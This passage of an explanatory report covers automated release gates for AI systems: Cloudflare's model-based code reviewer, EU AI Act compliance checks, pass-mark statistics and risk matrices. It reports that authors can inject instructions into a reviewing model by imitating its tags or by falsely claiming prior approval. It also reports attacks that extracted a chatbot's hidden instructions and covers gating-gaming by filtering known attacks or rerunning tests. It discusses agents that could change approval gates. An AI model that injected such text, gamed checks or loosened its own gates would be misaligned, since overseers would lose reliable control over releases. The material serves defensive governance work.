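Apart from the security exception, these tiers are based on the size of a change, not the harm it could do. The engineer who added employment gaps to the hiring model may have needed fewer than ten lines, which would put the change in the lowest tier. The one-line edit to Cook County's evaluation script would also fall in that tier. Size is a reasonable guide to how much reviewers have to read, but a company that used it for AI systems would also need to consider what the system does.

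If a fix is urgent, a human reviewer can comment "break glass". The system then approves the change whatever the models found, and records the override. This happened 288 times between 10 March and 9 April 2026, in 0.6% of 48,095 proposed changes.

The low figure does not show that the reviewer is accurate, because most changes were never blocked and so needed no override. If the reviewer had blocked 3,000 changes, 288 overrides would be nearly one in ten. However, some overrides may not have been responses to wrong findings, since engineers can also use the command when a model provider is down. The 288 also do not include "won't fix" replies from developers, which lead the system to treat a finding as resolved.

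Neither account includes an error rate. Cloudflare describes the reviewer's accuracy as "impressive" and lists things it regularly struggles with, including the reasons behind a system's design and the effects of a change on other systems. To measure its errors, engineers would have to check a sample of the findings for false alarms and a sample of the approved changes for faults the models missed.

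### When the checker is a language model

OPA gives the same answer whenever it receives the same record and the same rules. If the answer is wrong, an engineer can find the faulty line, correct it and add the case to the tests. A language model may judge the same change differently the second time, and its mistakes can't be traced to a line that someone can correct. Engineers can learn how often it is wrong only by comparing its answers with people's.

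Foalem and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to help sort their policy files. They reviewed the model's labels themselves in a pilot sample of 111 and found that about 15% needed substantial discussion and replacement. This figure is not an estimate for Cloudflare, which uses much newer models for a different job.

When a language model does the checking, part of the policy is also in the prompt. Cloudflare tells its security model to ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. This prevents a flood of speculative warnings, and Cloudflare considers such instructions the most valuable part of the prompts. The instruction also sets how much risk the company will tolerate, as a threshold does, but without a number that people could inspect or dispute, and anyone who edits it can make the check less strict.

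The model that reviews a change can differ from one run to the next. When a model is overloaded, Cloudflare's system switches to the previous generation of that model, so two similar changes on the same day may be reviewed by different models. The evidence record for a model-based check therefore needs to include the model's version and the prompt as well as the result.

Authors can also try to influence a reviewer that reads their text. At Cloudflare, an engineer could have inserted instructions into the coordinating model's prompt by imitating its tags in the description of a change. The company now strips those tags out, but an author could still claim in a plain sentence that the security team has already approved the change. Such a claim can't change OPA's decision, though a false value in the input record can.

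Cloudflare has moved some checks from language models to fixed rules. Reimann reports that the company now supplies linters, programs that compare code with fixed patterns, for requirements that software can verify mechanically. A linter finds a violation in milliseconds, while the AI reviewer takes minutes. Language models are more useful for questions that can't be reduced to a pattern, and Cloudflare also uses one to check whether reports on failures clearly explain what happened.

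AI agents now also repair failed pipeline runs, which raises the question of whether they may alter the approval gates. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) distinguishes between an agent that fixes code and one that changes the pipeline's own rules, such as its approval gates. The paper examines research prototypes and commercial products, relying partly on vendors' documentation, and finds none that let an agent change those rules without a person's approval. It also warns that companies may extend agents' permissions in small steps, each of which looks reasonable, until people no longer control releases in practice. At the hiring company, anyone who can edit the Rego file can delete the rule that requires a named approver, so edits to that file need approval at least as strict as that for a new version of the hiring model.

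## The EU AI Act turned into 43 automated checks

The hiring company wrote its own release rules, so it could write them in terms a computer can evaluate. A company in the European Union must also follow legislation, which is much vaguer. The EU AI Act of 2024 requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy for some systems and an examination of their data for "possible biases", but gives no number for either. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turned the Act's main technical requirements into 43 pass-or-fail checks and tried them on two commercial systems.

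### What the Act requires, and from when

The Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, so the hypothetical hiring model would be high-risk if the company operated in the EU.

Articles 8 to 15 set the technical requirements for these systems. Article 8 is the general duty to comply, taking account of the state of the art. Under Article 9, the provider (usually the company that developed the system) must manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use. Article 10 covers training and test data, Article 11 technical documentation, Article 12 logs, and Article 13 the information that users need. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system and intervene, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A breach can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide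 annual turnover.

These duties no longer take effect on 2 August 2026, the date Paul and Nandy give. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the delay to technical standards and national assessment arrangements that were not ready in time. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before the old deadline.

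For systems already on the market before the new date, the requirements apply only once their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that puts its hiring model into service in November 2027 might therefore not have to comply with Articles 8 to 15 for years, depending on what counts as a significant change.

Article 50 already requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a way that software can detect. Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

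### The six modules

Paul and Nandy group their checks into six modules, which run at three points in the pipeline.

| Module | Checks | Articles | When it runs | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | 7 | 10, 11, 53 | Before deployment | Where the data came from |
| Risk registry | 8 | 9 | Before deployment | Changes that call for a new risk assessment |
| Robustness testing | 9 | 15 | At the deployment gate | Resistance to attacks and trick questions |
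| Output monitoring | 5 | 10, 13 | At the deployment gate | Bias in the answers, and marking of generated content |
| Oversight hooks | 7 | 14 | After release | Whether people review enough of what the system does |
| Audit logging | 7 | 12 | After release | Complete, tamper-evident records |

The checks are Rego rules. The pipeline stores each result with the article it concerns, so an auditor can search the evidence by article number. The division by stage is not quite strict, because one of the risk registry's signals uses the last 24 hours of live answers, so part of that module has to keep running after release.

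The data lineage checks follow the way the Act divides responsibility. Most companies build on a language model that another company trained, and Article 53 requires the company that trained it to publish a summary of the training data. Paul and Nandy's check verifies only that the summary exists and that software can read it. They ask for much more about data controlled by the company building on the model. That company must record the source of each example it used to adapt the model and who labelled it. If its system searches a collection of documents, the company must also keep a fingerprint of the collection and log which passages went into each answer.

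Bias is harder to check in a chatbot than in the hiring model, because a chatbot doesn't produce a list of accepted and rejected people to compare. The output monitoring module sends the chatbot the same request many times, changing only one detail about the person asking, such as age, income or nationality. It measures eight features of each answer, including how cautious it is, how strongly it recommends something, how hard it is to read and how many figures it contains. The check passes if statistical tests find no significant difference between groups on any of the eight.

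This rule has a drawback that Paul and Nandy do not discuss. Small samples rarely produce significant differences, so a company that sends 50 requests is more likely to pass than one that sends 500 to the same chatbot. The results also include the size of each difference, which would let a careful reader notice the problem, but the company would still pass. Requiring a minimum sample size would make it harder for companies to pass by testing less.

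For robustness, the company declares its own pass mark and the reasons for it, and the check also verifies that the mark is not below a minimum for the field. The Act leaves the numbers open, so for every check Paul and Nandy want any chosen number in the evidence record with its source, where an assessor can dispute it.

### A rebuilt index

The first of the two systems is a chatbot for a regulated advisory service. The chatbot counts as high-risk because it bears on people's creditworthiness. It answers 12,000 questions a day. For each question, software searches an index of 84,000 documents and gives the best matches to a language model, which writes the answer. When the documents change, the company rebuilds the index.

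Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised the chatbot's hallucination rate (the share of answers containing invented or unsupported statements) from 3.2% to 7.1%. Paul and Nandy measured this on a fixed set of 500 questions, so bad answers rose from 16 to about 35. If customers' questions resembled the test questions, bad answers per day would have risen from roughly 380 to 850.

The model's weights had not changed, and nothing crashed. The company audited the chatbot by hand every quarter, so a fault that began just after an audit could have lasted nearly three months. The chatbot's documentation, an IBM FactSheet, did not change. Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment (the formal procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements) only after a "substantial modification", and it is unclear whether a rebuilt index qualifies.

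Paul and Nandy's check compares hashes, digital fingerprints that change if even one character of a file does. The pipeline stores the hash of the document collection when the company assesses the chatbot. After a rebuild, it computes the hash again. If the two differ, the check fails and the company has to reassess the system. The check caught the first of the three rebuilds.

A hash comparison detects every change to the documents but doesn't show whether the change did any harm. The check would fail whether someone corrected a spelling mistake or replaced half the collection. The rise in hallucinations was visible only because someone repeated a fixed set of questions. The reassessment would need to include those questions, because the robustness tests that Paul and Nandy describe consist of attacks and attempts at deception, and a chatbot could resist all of those and still get a lending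 rule wrong.

At a company that rebuilds its index every week, the check would also fail every week, usually for harmless reasons. Nirujan and colleagues cite research by Leest and colleagues (2026) showing that poorly adjusted monitoring produces so many unhelpful alarms that some teams ignore it or switch it off. The same could easily happen here if a person had to investigate every rebuild.

### Matching the response to the change

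Paul and Nandy propose that software handle the routine cases. The risk registry monitors five kinds of drift: a shift in the chatbot's answers, a change in its documents, an edited prompt, a change to an adapter (a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model), and a new ability found in monthly tests. The response to drift has three levels.

| Level | Response | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software reruns the robustness tests | 4 hours |
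| 2 | The same, and a person reviews the risk assessment | 48 hours |
| 3 | A full conformity reassessment | No set limit |

New abilities always go to level 3, because nobody could have assessed the risks of something the system was not known to do.

If the chatbot keeps running during a level 2 review, it will give another 24,000 answers before the 48 hours are up. The company could avoid this by testing a rebuilt index before it goes live, as it would a new model. That would delay the updated documents a little, which seems acceptable for credit advice.

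Human oversight also has three levels, which depend on how independently the system acts and how serious a mistake would be. The hiring company examples in the table are invented.

| Mode | What happens | Suitable for | Example at the hiring company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | The system waits until a person approves | Actions that nobody can undo | Sending a rejection |
| Asynchronous | The system acts, and a person reviews the action within a set time | Reversible actions with moderate risk | Moving an applicant to another recruiter's list |
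| Statistical | The system acts, and people review a sample | Routine actions | Writing the reason for a ranking |

The levels are needed because people cannot approve everything. An AI agent may look up a customer, score the risk and make a recommendation in under two seconds, faster than anyone could read the result. A review queue provides no oversight if nobody has time to read it, so Paul and Nandy also compare the number of waiting cases with the number reviewers can handle.

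The chatbot's company reviewed 50 of the 12,000 answers a day, or 0.4%. That sample failed Paul and Nandy's check, because 50 answers are far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. But sampling may be the wrong mode of review for this system at any sample size, because someone could act on bad credit advice before a reviewer has read it. Software can enforce the mode a company has chosen and log the choice, but a person still has to judge whether an action can be undone.

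### How well the checks performed

Paul and Nandy compared the checks with a manual audit of the chatbot, in which lawyers and engineers went through Articles 8 to 15. The audit found eight problems, and the checks found all eight.

Two of them concerned changes made without a review: the index rebuilds, and three edits to the prompts over eight weeks. Another was the small sample of reviewed answers. The company had also never tested the chatbot against attacks. When Paul and Nandy tried 200 attacks, 23% extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions and 8% got it to give prohibited advice. The company hadn't tested for bias either. Paul and Nandy's 500 test questions showed significant differences between groups in three of the eight features, mostly in how cautious the answers were and how strongly they recommended something.

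The remaining three concerned records. The logs did not include a setting that makes the chatbot vary its answers, so if two customers received contradictory advice, nobody could later explain why. A third of the 42,000 examples used to adapt the model came from a contractor with no documented quality process. The company's list of 14 risks omitted the model's ability to reason through regulations in several steps, which it had gained during that adaptation.

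The second system writes 3,500 pieces of marketing text a day. The checks again found all four problems that the manual audit had found. The output carried no machine-readable mark, the descriptions of beauty products varied with the customer's demographic group, and there was no record of what was overrepresented in the old advertising copy used for training. The fourth problem was that the safety filter, which blocked 99.2% of openly harmful text, let through 34% of 150 claims designed to be technically true but misleading.

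The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours of work, and the automated one took 18. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing failures the software flagged, so almost all the time saved came from automating evidence collection. The tests that run before a release add about 45 minutes to the pipeline, including 32 minutes for robustness tests.

A company that audits every quarter would save 216 hours a year if each audit took 54 fewer hours. Some of that time would go to writing the checks, connecting them to the company's systems and keeping them up to date, but Paul and Nandy give no figures for this work.

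### What the evaluation leaves open

The checks found all twelve problems, but twelve is a small sample. A set of checks that missed one problem in five would still find all twelve about 7% of the time. The result would also mean less if the people who built the checks already knew what the auditors had found, and Paul and Nandy do not report whether they did. Both systems were commercial text generators, so the results are little evidence of how the checks would perform on AI in policing or education, which Annex III also covers.

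Paul and Nandy don't report the number of false alarms either. We know the software flagged the eight real problems with the chatbot, but not how many other failures people examined and dismissed. If there were 30, a good part of the 14 hours was spent on false alarms, and the team would have had to spend similar time on them at every audit. Paul and Nandy report "43/43" coverage of Articles 8 to 15, but the 43 are their own criteria, so the figure doesn't show what the list omits.

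Most of the chatbot's problems were missing items, such as a log entry, a test or a review, which software is well suited to finding. Software would have more trouble detecting a badly reasoned risk assessment, and the auditors don't seem to have objected to one in either system.

The checks also depend on Paul and Nandy's reading of the law, and they acknowledge that others may reasonably disagree until courts, regulators and standards settle the meaning. They also admit that an earlier version of their work misstated what the Act requires for documenting training data. It framed the problem as documenting every sample, whereas the Act asks for a general description and a summary from whoever trained the underlying model. A check containing an error like this would repeat it at every release, though the company could correct it everywhere by editing one file.

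Similarly, three of the marketing system's four problems were probably not breaches of the Act. They fall under Articles 10, 11 and 15, but Articles 8 to 15 apply only to high-risk systems, and Paul and Nandy class this one as limited-risk. Fixing the problems might still be sensible, but a company that wanted its checks to match the risk would need to decide which of the 43 apply to a marketing tool and which apply only to credit advice.

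Paul and Nandy say three of the twelve problems could trigger penalties: the lack of human oversight, the lack of continuous risk management and the missing mark on generated content. After the postponement, marking generated content is the only one of these three duties that already applies.

Paul and Nandy leave the company's quality management system, the conformity assessment procedure and the registration of the AI system out of the pipeline because these are organisational processes. They also assume that someone has already classified the system correctly. If a company wrongly decided its chatbot was not high-risk, it could skip the checks, and the pipeline would not detect the mistake.

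### Standards for continuous assessment

Many of the numbers in these checks are provisional, and Paul and Nandy expect to replace them once harmonised standards are available. These European standards, written at the European Commission's request, translate a law into technical detail, and a company that follows them can generally presume that it complies with the law.

In January 2026, ETSI, one of the EU's three official standards organisations, published *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, version 1.1.1), a method for assessing AI systems continuously. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) presented it as support for the Act's rules on monitoring systems after release. Because it is a technical specification and not a harmonised standard, following it brings no presumption of compliance. The Act does not mandate the method, as stated in the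 specification, but ETSI expects future harmonised standards to require something similar.

Under the specification, a company writes down each requirement, how and how often to measure it, and what result is acceptable. Software then takes the measurements and updates the AI system's conformity status. ETSI requires the company to justify each threshold by the system's intended use and risk class, and sets no general thresholds itself. The company must also name an owner for each system who has the authority to accept risks.

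One of ETSI's two worked examples is an assistant that summarises customer support tickets and might reveal personal data. The threshold is 0.5% of outputs and log entries, and the assistant passes with 0.3%, or 30 in every 10,000. ETSI says a threshold of zero would be impractical because the software that detects personal data raises false alarms. In the example, though, the engineering team documents 0.5% as an acceptable risk. That decision may belong with the named risk owner, since some of those outputs could expose customers' phone numbers.

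The other example is a model that forecasts sales for an online shop. An index of how far the live data have moved from the training data reaches 0.27, above the threshold of 0.20, and the system's status changes to temporarily non-conformant. The company then has eight days to retrain the model, and nothing in the example stops the forecasts in the meantime. Letting them continue is reasonable for stock levels, where a mistake costs money, but a fail-closed gate would be safer for credit advice.

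The specification excludes a risk from the assessment once the company accepts it, which could cause trouble. Taken literally, a company that accepted a hallucination rate of 3.2% could stop measuring it and miss a rise to 7.1%. The company with the ticket assistant takes a better approach, tolerating some leaks but continuing to count them.

### Other designs that block or tier releases

Nirujan and colleagues describe several other pipelines that enforce such rules. *From Policy to Pipeline* (Butt, Iqbal and Arshad, 2026) proposes fail-closed gates at every stage from data preparation to operation. A model passes a gate only if its evidence satisfies the rules for that stage, and the pipeline signs and keeps the evidence. At the hiring company, such a gate could stop a model with incomplete data before the company paid to train it.

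Nweke and Yeng's (2026) O-C-K-E model, designed for AI systems that verify people's identity, connects each legal obligation to a technical control, an executable check and the evidence the check produces. The gate can block a release if evidence is missing or unverifiable. If a regulator changed an obligation, the company could follow the links to find every check that needed rewriting.

Eraganeni (2026) comes closest to the hiring company's three tiers. It requires models with a higher assessed risk to pass fairness and explanation checks and get a person's approval, while other models go through a lighter process. *Governance-as-Code* scales its response to the kind of change and action, but it doesn't first choose the checks based on the system's risk. The two designs could work together, with the risk tier determining which of the 43 checks are mandatory.

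Few of the 44 studies show such designs in long-term use, though Nirujan and colleagues give no exact number and call their grading of the evidence interpretive. Human oversight gets relatively little attention, and few studies offer a concrete way to assign responsibility or build people's decisions into the pipeline.

Even good measurements are often narrow in scope. One pipeline in the review, for a model that identifies phishing, detected drift within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second. This shows that monitoring need not slow a system down, but it doesn't show that anyone made better decisions because of the alarm. Nirujan and colleagues call for studies that follow organisations over time and record maintenance costs, reliability and whether people keep using the tools. Such a study could show whether the chatbot's engineers still investigate a hash check that has failed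 every week for a year.

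## Choosing a pass mark: the arithmetic for one chatbot

The credit chatbot failed its robustness check because too many of 200 attacks succeeded. The EU AI Act sets no numerical limit, since Article 15 requires only "appropriate levels" of robustness. Paul and Nandy propose a short rule for turning that phrase into a number.

### From "appropriate" to 92%

The rule sets a threshold for the pass rate, the share of attacks that the chatbot resists:

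```
threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerated loss)
```

The baseline is the pass rate the company claims in its technical documentation. The tolerated loss is the largest drop from that rate the company will accept. The floor is the lowest rate acceptable in the field, whatever the company has claimed. The threshold is either the baseline minus the tolerated loss or the floor, whichever is higher.

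Paul and Nandy do not publish the three inputs for this chatbot, so the ones here are invented. The baseline is 95%, the tolerated loss is 3 points and the floor is 90%. Subtracting the tolerated loss from the baseline gives 92%, which is above the floor, so the threshold is 92%.

| Input | Example | Who chooses it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95% | The company, in its technical documentation | A modest claim lowers the threshold |
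| Tolerated loss | 3 points | The company | No outsider has to agree to it |
| Floor | 90% | The company, citing a published benchmark or, once there is one, a harmonised standard | The company can cite an easy benchmark |

Only the floor could be set outside the company, and for now it mostly isn't. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management. The others are still in development.

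The threshold can also drop from one release to the next. If the new version scores 92% and the company documents that as the new baseline, the next subtraction gives 89%, so the threshold falls to the 90% floor. The company could prevent this by keeping the original baseline until someone with authority approves a change.

If one question in 100 were an attack, the chatbot would face 120 attacks a day. Six would succeed at a pass rate of 95%, and nearly ten at 92%. Tolerating that three-point loss would therefore mean about 1,300 more successful attacks a year, a more useful figure than the percentage for whoever has to accept the risk.

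The harm also depends on what the attack achieves. The 23% of attacks that extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions would mostly embarrass the company, while the 8% that produced prohibited advice could cost a customer money. Paul and Nandy require a separate result for each class of attack, so the company could set a stricter threshold for the more harmful class.

### What 200 attacks can show

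Sixteen of the 200 attacks (8%) succeed, so the pass rate is exactly 92%. The chatbot would just pass with the invented inputs. Paul and Nandy report that it failed, so their threshold must have been higher.

The number of successful attacks, 16, is partly due to luck. Another 200 attacks of the same kind might have succeeded 12 times, or 21. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true success rate, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For 16 successes in 200, that range is about 5% to 13%. The chatbot's true pass rate could therefore be 95%, as good as the baseline, or 87%, which is below the floor.

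A chatbot that gives in to 1.5% of attacks would still resist all 200 in the test about one time in 20. A perfect score therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1.5%. For any test without a failure, dividing three by the number of attacks gives the approximate limit, so the company would need about 3,000 attacks without a failure to rule out rates above 0.1%.

The company has to decide how to allow for luck. It could pass the chatbot if the measured attack success rate is no higher than the 8% threshold, which means at most 16 successes in 200 attacks. Or it could require a result that would be unlikely if the true rate were as high as 8%, which means at most nine successes in 200. The table gives a chatbot's chance of passing under each rule, and under the stricter rule with 2,000 attacks.

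| True attack success rate | At most 16 of 200 | At most 9 of 200 | At most 139 of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (better than required) | 91% | 23% | 96% |
| 8% (exactly at the threshold) | 57% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% (worse than required) | 21% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The first rule releases a substandard chatbot about one time in five. The second almost never does, but it blocks a chatbot that is better than required about three times in four. With 2,000 attacks, the company can avoid most errors of both kinds. But the robustness tests already take 32 minutes, and running ten times as many could take more than five hours. That seems reasonable for a new model that gives credit advice, but excessive for a spelling correction in the prompt.

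These figures assume that the test attacks resemble the ones the chatbot will face. Real attackers look for whatever works and share it, so the true rate may lie well outside the interval. They can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Fifty answers out of 12,000

Paul and Nandy found that the 50 answers staff read each day were too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality at 95% confidence. A "5% deviation in quality" can mean two different things.

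It could mean that if 5% of the answers are faulty, the reviewers should have a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty answer. This takes 59 answers, because the chance that all 59 are sound is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%. It could also mean that the reviewers should be able to estimate the share of faulty answers to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This takes about 385 answers in the worst case, when half of all answers are faulty.

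Paul and Nandy do not print their formula, but they call the company's sample of 50 "far short". That is only nine short of 59, so they probably meant a number closer to 385. If each answer takes four minutes to review, 59 answers would take about four hours a day and 385 would take nearly 26 hours. A company that copied the phrase into its own rules without the formula could hire either one part-time reviewer or more than three full-time ones.

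When the hallucination rate rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, the expected number of bad answers in a daily sample of 50 rose from 1.6 to 3.6, which is too small a change to distinguish from ordinary daily variation. Over a week the reviewers read 350 answers, and the expected number rises from 11 to 25, which would rarely happen by chance. The existing sample could have exposed the problem within about a week of the rate reaching 7.1%, provided the reviewers recognised invented statements and somebody added up their results.

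### False blocks and repeated attempts

A check can also fail a sound system. If each of the 43 checks did this 1% of the time, independently of the others, a gate that required all 43 to pass would block a sound release about 35% of the time. In Paul and Nandy's design, 14 of the checks run after release, so only 29 could block it. Requiring all 29 to pass would still block a sound release about 25% of the time.

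The real figure depends on the kind of check. A check for a missing file hardly ever raises a false alarm, and related checks tend to fail together, which reduces the total. Most false alarms will come from checks that rely on statistics, such as the bias check.

That check compares eight features of the chatbot's answers across groups of customers. Eight independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm 34% of the time. Paul and Nandy use a Holm correction to limit this risk. It ranks the eight results from strongest to weakest evidence of a difference. The strongest must meet a standard eight times stricter than usual, the next seven times stricter, and so on, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. But the check varies the customer's age, income, region or nationality, and gender. If the company corrected the eight tests separately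 for each of these four attributes, the overall chance of a false alarm could be about 19%.

An engineer whose release fails for no good reason will probably run the test again, but rerunning can also let through a release that ought to fail. Suppose a bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck on each run. If the engineer runs the test up to ten times and stops at the first pass, the version gets through about 40% of the time. The result can differ between runs even if the engineer changes nothing, because the company has set this chatbot to vary its answers.

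The company could allow only one repeat of a failed check. If all 43 checks had a 1% false-alarm rate, an independent repeat would cut the chance of blocking a sound release from 35% to below 0.5%. It would also raise the chance that a given check passes a bad release from 5% to almost 10%. To avoid that increase, the company could score all runs of an unchanged version together, so that three runs of 200 attacks give a score out of 600. The evidence record would then have to include the failed runs.

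After the first failure, the engineer can see which 16 attacks succeeded and add a filter that blocks those exact phrases. The chatbot then resists all 200 attacks, though slightly different ones might work as well as before. To prevent this, somebody outside the team could keep a large bank of attacks, draw 200 at random for each attempt and retire any that the engineers have seen.

One fresh set of attacks may be harder than another, so a lower score doesn't always mean a worse chatbot. The company could use fresh attacks at the gate and keep a fixed set, like Paul and Nandy's 500 questions about the chatbot's subject, to track changes over time. It would still have to limit the number of attempts, because each fresh set gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck.

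### When more review is worth the money

Once the chatbot has passed, somebody has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or pay to reduce it. The company could, for instance, have a person read each answer before the customer sees it. A simple rule is to add the review when it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs:

```
error rate × share of errors caught × average loss > cost of review
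```

Suppose 0.5% of answers contain an error that costs the customer €500 on average, and reviewers catch 80% of those errors. Review then saves 0.005 × 0.8 × €500, or €2 per answer. A four-minute review at €45 an hour costs €3, so reviewing every answer would cost more than it saves.

A tenth of the questions might come from customers who are about to sign a loan, where the average loss is €2,000. Reviewing those 1,200 answers would take 80 hours of work a day and cost €3,600, but it would prevent €9,600 of losses, or €8 an answer. The rule therefore helps the company assign its reviewers to the answers where review prevents the most loss.

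The result depends on whose losses the company counts. The company pays the reviewers, but customers bear most of the losses. If the company counted only the refunds it expected to pay, it might conclude that even the loan questions needed no review.

The rule is much weaker for rare, severe harms. An error could cause €10 million of losses if, for example, thousands of customers acted on the same wrong lending rule before anyone noticed. If the chance of such an error is one in 10 million for each answer, review saves an average of 80 cents an answer, less than the €3 it costs, but at one in a million it saves €8 and is well worth it.

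The company has no good way to tell which is right. To rule out a chance of one in a million, it would need about three million answers without such an error, which is the chatbot's entire output for 250 days. By then the company would have rebuilt the index about 35 times, so the early answers would have come from a somewhat different system.

Averaging also makes a one-in-a-million chance of losing €10 million count the same as a certain loss of €10. Any company can pay €10, but losing €10 million might bankrupt it, and savings on other people's answers don't help a customer who has lost a home. For catastrophic risks, NIST's framework advises safely stopping development and deployment, rather than relying on averages, until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently.

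### Risk matrices

When organisations lack good numbers, they often use a risk matrix, a grid that combines a rough likelihood with a rough severity to give a rating. Paul and Nandy's second level of response to drift includes a review of one. A simple matrix might look like this:

| Chance in a year | Loss under €100,000 | €100,000 to €1 million | Over €1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Medium | High | High |
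| 10% to 50% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

The matrix gives a High rating to a 55% chance of paying €110,000 for customer complaints, which is an expected loss of €60,500. The matrix gives only a Medium rating to a 9% chance that a wrong lending rule costs €50 million, although that expected loss is €4.5 million, about 74 times larger.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that, because of the mathematics of the grid, a risk matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Cox found that when the frequent harms are mild and the severe ones rare, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. That may well be the pattern for a chatbot, which makes many small mistakes and occasionally a disastrous one. Cox also noted that little rigorous research had tested whether matrices improve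 decisions.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the theorem behind this criticism, which sets out when a matrix can agree with a numerical ranking. A matrix that agrees with expected losses can't give its top rating to anything in the lowest likelihood band, because that band goes down to zero and so includes almost impossible events with tiny expected losses. Rating every possible catastrophe as High can still be a sensible precaution, but the matrix then no longer ranks risks by expected loss.

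Some practitioners still defend matrices. Talbot (2018) accepts that they can mislead, especially when inexperienced or biased people use them, but values them for making priorities more consistent, keeping workshops on track and provoking discussion that can be more useful than the rating itself. In another reply, Talbot agrees with most of what the critics wrote but argues that their findings apply mainly within the scope of their studies, because studying a poorly defined matrix without the information people bring to it reveals little about how matrices work in practice.

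This reply is a good reason to use a matrix in a meeting, where someone can object that the wrong lending rule deserves more than a Medium, but it does not refute Cox's arithmetic. In a pipeline nobody discusses the rating, so software that picks the checks from the rating alone would give the €50 million risk the lighter set.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing the ratings with ranges of values and probability distributions. The company would then record the chance of the €10 million error as between one in 10 million and one in a million. It still wouldn't know whether to pay for review, but the person deciding would see that the answer depends on the true chance of the error, which nobody knows.

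### Who decides what is acceptable

Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, a provider's safeguards for a high-risk system must leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*, amended text). This applies to the risk from each hazard and to the system's overall risk, so a chatbot that rarely gives prohibited advice could still fail because of its biased answers.

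The article gives no figure for acceptable risk and doesn't specify who judges it. In practice the provider has to make the first judgement, and a regulator may dispute it.

Article 9 limits how the provider reaches its judgement. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls where appropriate for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give users the necessary information. Read literally, Article 9 bars the company from refusing a feasible improvement to the chatbot's design just because the improvement failed the expected-cost rule.

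The provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Because of the word "prior", a company whose chatbot scored 91% against the threshold of 92% couldn't then raise the tolerated loss from 3 points to 4 and declare a pass. A record of when the company set each input and ran the test would expose such a change. The word "probabilistic" is less precise. The Act doesn't specify whether a measured 92% is enough or whether the company must also allow for luck, and in the earlier table that choice changed a sound chatbot's chance of passing from 91% to 23%.

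*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* argues that the Act's proportional safeguards need further guidance to remain effective, and contrasts them with the voluntary guidelines the United States relies on. The main American guidelines come from NIST, whose framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST says acceptable risk depends heavily on context and expects it to change as systems and norms do. It also concedes that its framework may not yet be readily applicable where nobody has settled how to specify a tolerance.

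NIST asks only for a reasonable tolerance where no other rule applies, so a company could follow its advice with a threshold of 92%, or of 85% if it could defend that figure. The framework is voluntary, so no regulator enforces it directly. NIST has an organisation's governing authorities set the policies that direct its risk tolerance, which implies that the engineer who builds the robustness check shouldn't also decide that a rise of three percentage points in successful attacks is acceptable.

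The same gap affects governments that use AI. NAIAC (2023), the committee that advised the US president on AI, pointed out that the federal government would need to define its own risk tolerance. NIST (2026) published a draft of the framework's second version in December, renaming it the SI Risk Management Framework because the administration prefers the term "super intelligence". According to *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), the draft keeps the overall structure and clarifies who does what in managing risk. NIST is taking comments until 8 February 2027.

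## US banks: validation scaled to how much a model matters

Banking is probably the longest-running example of controls that get stricter as a statistical model matters more. US bank regulators were already asking banks to match the checks on a model to its importance twelve years before NIST published its framework. Banks have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan, estimate possible losses and look for money laundering. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit scoring models for its bank examiners as early as 1997.

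### The 2011 guidance

In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Model risk is the risk of losses or bad decisions from relying on a model that is wrong or unsuited to its use. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the guidance in 2017.

Under SR 11-7, a bank kept an inventory of its models, had someone independent validate them, and monitored them in use. Osterrieder's lecture slides on AI in finance also list change control and tiering by risk. Validation determines whether a model works as intended and where it stops working. It goes further than a pipeline check because the validator also assesses whether the model's design makes sense.

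The guiding principle was effective challenge, which the Federal Reserve defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators have the wrong incentives if their bonuses depend on the model's launch, lack competence if they can't follow the statistics, and lack influence if the developers can ignore their reports.

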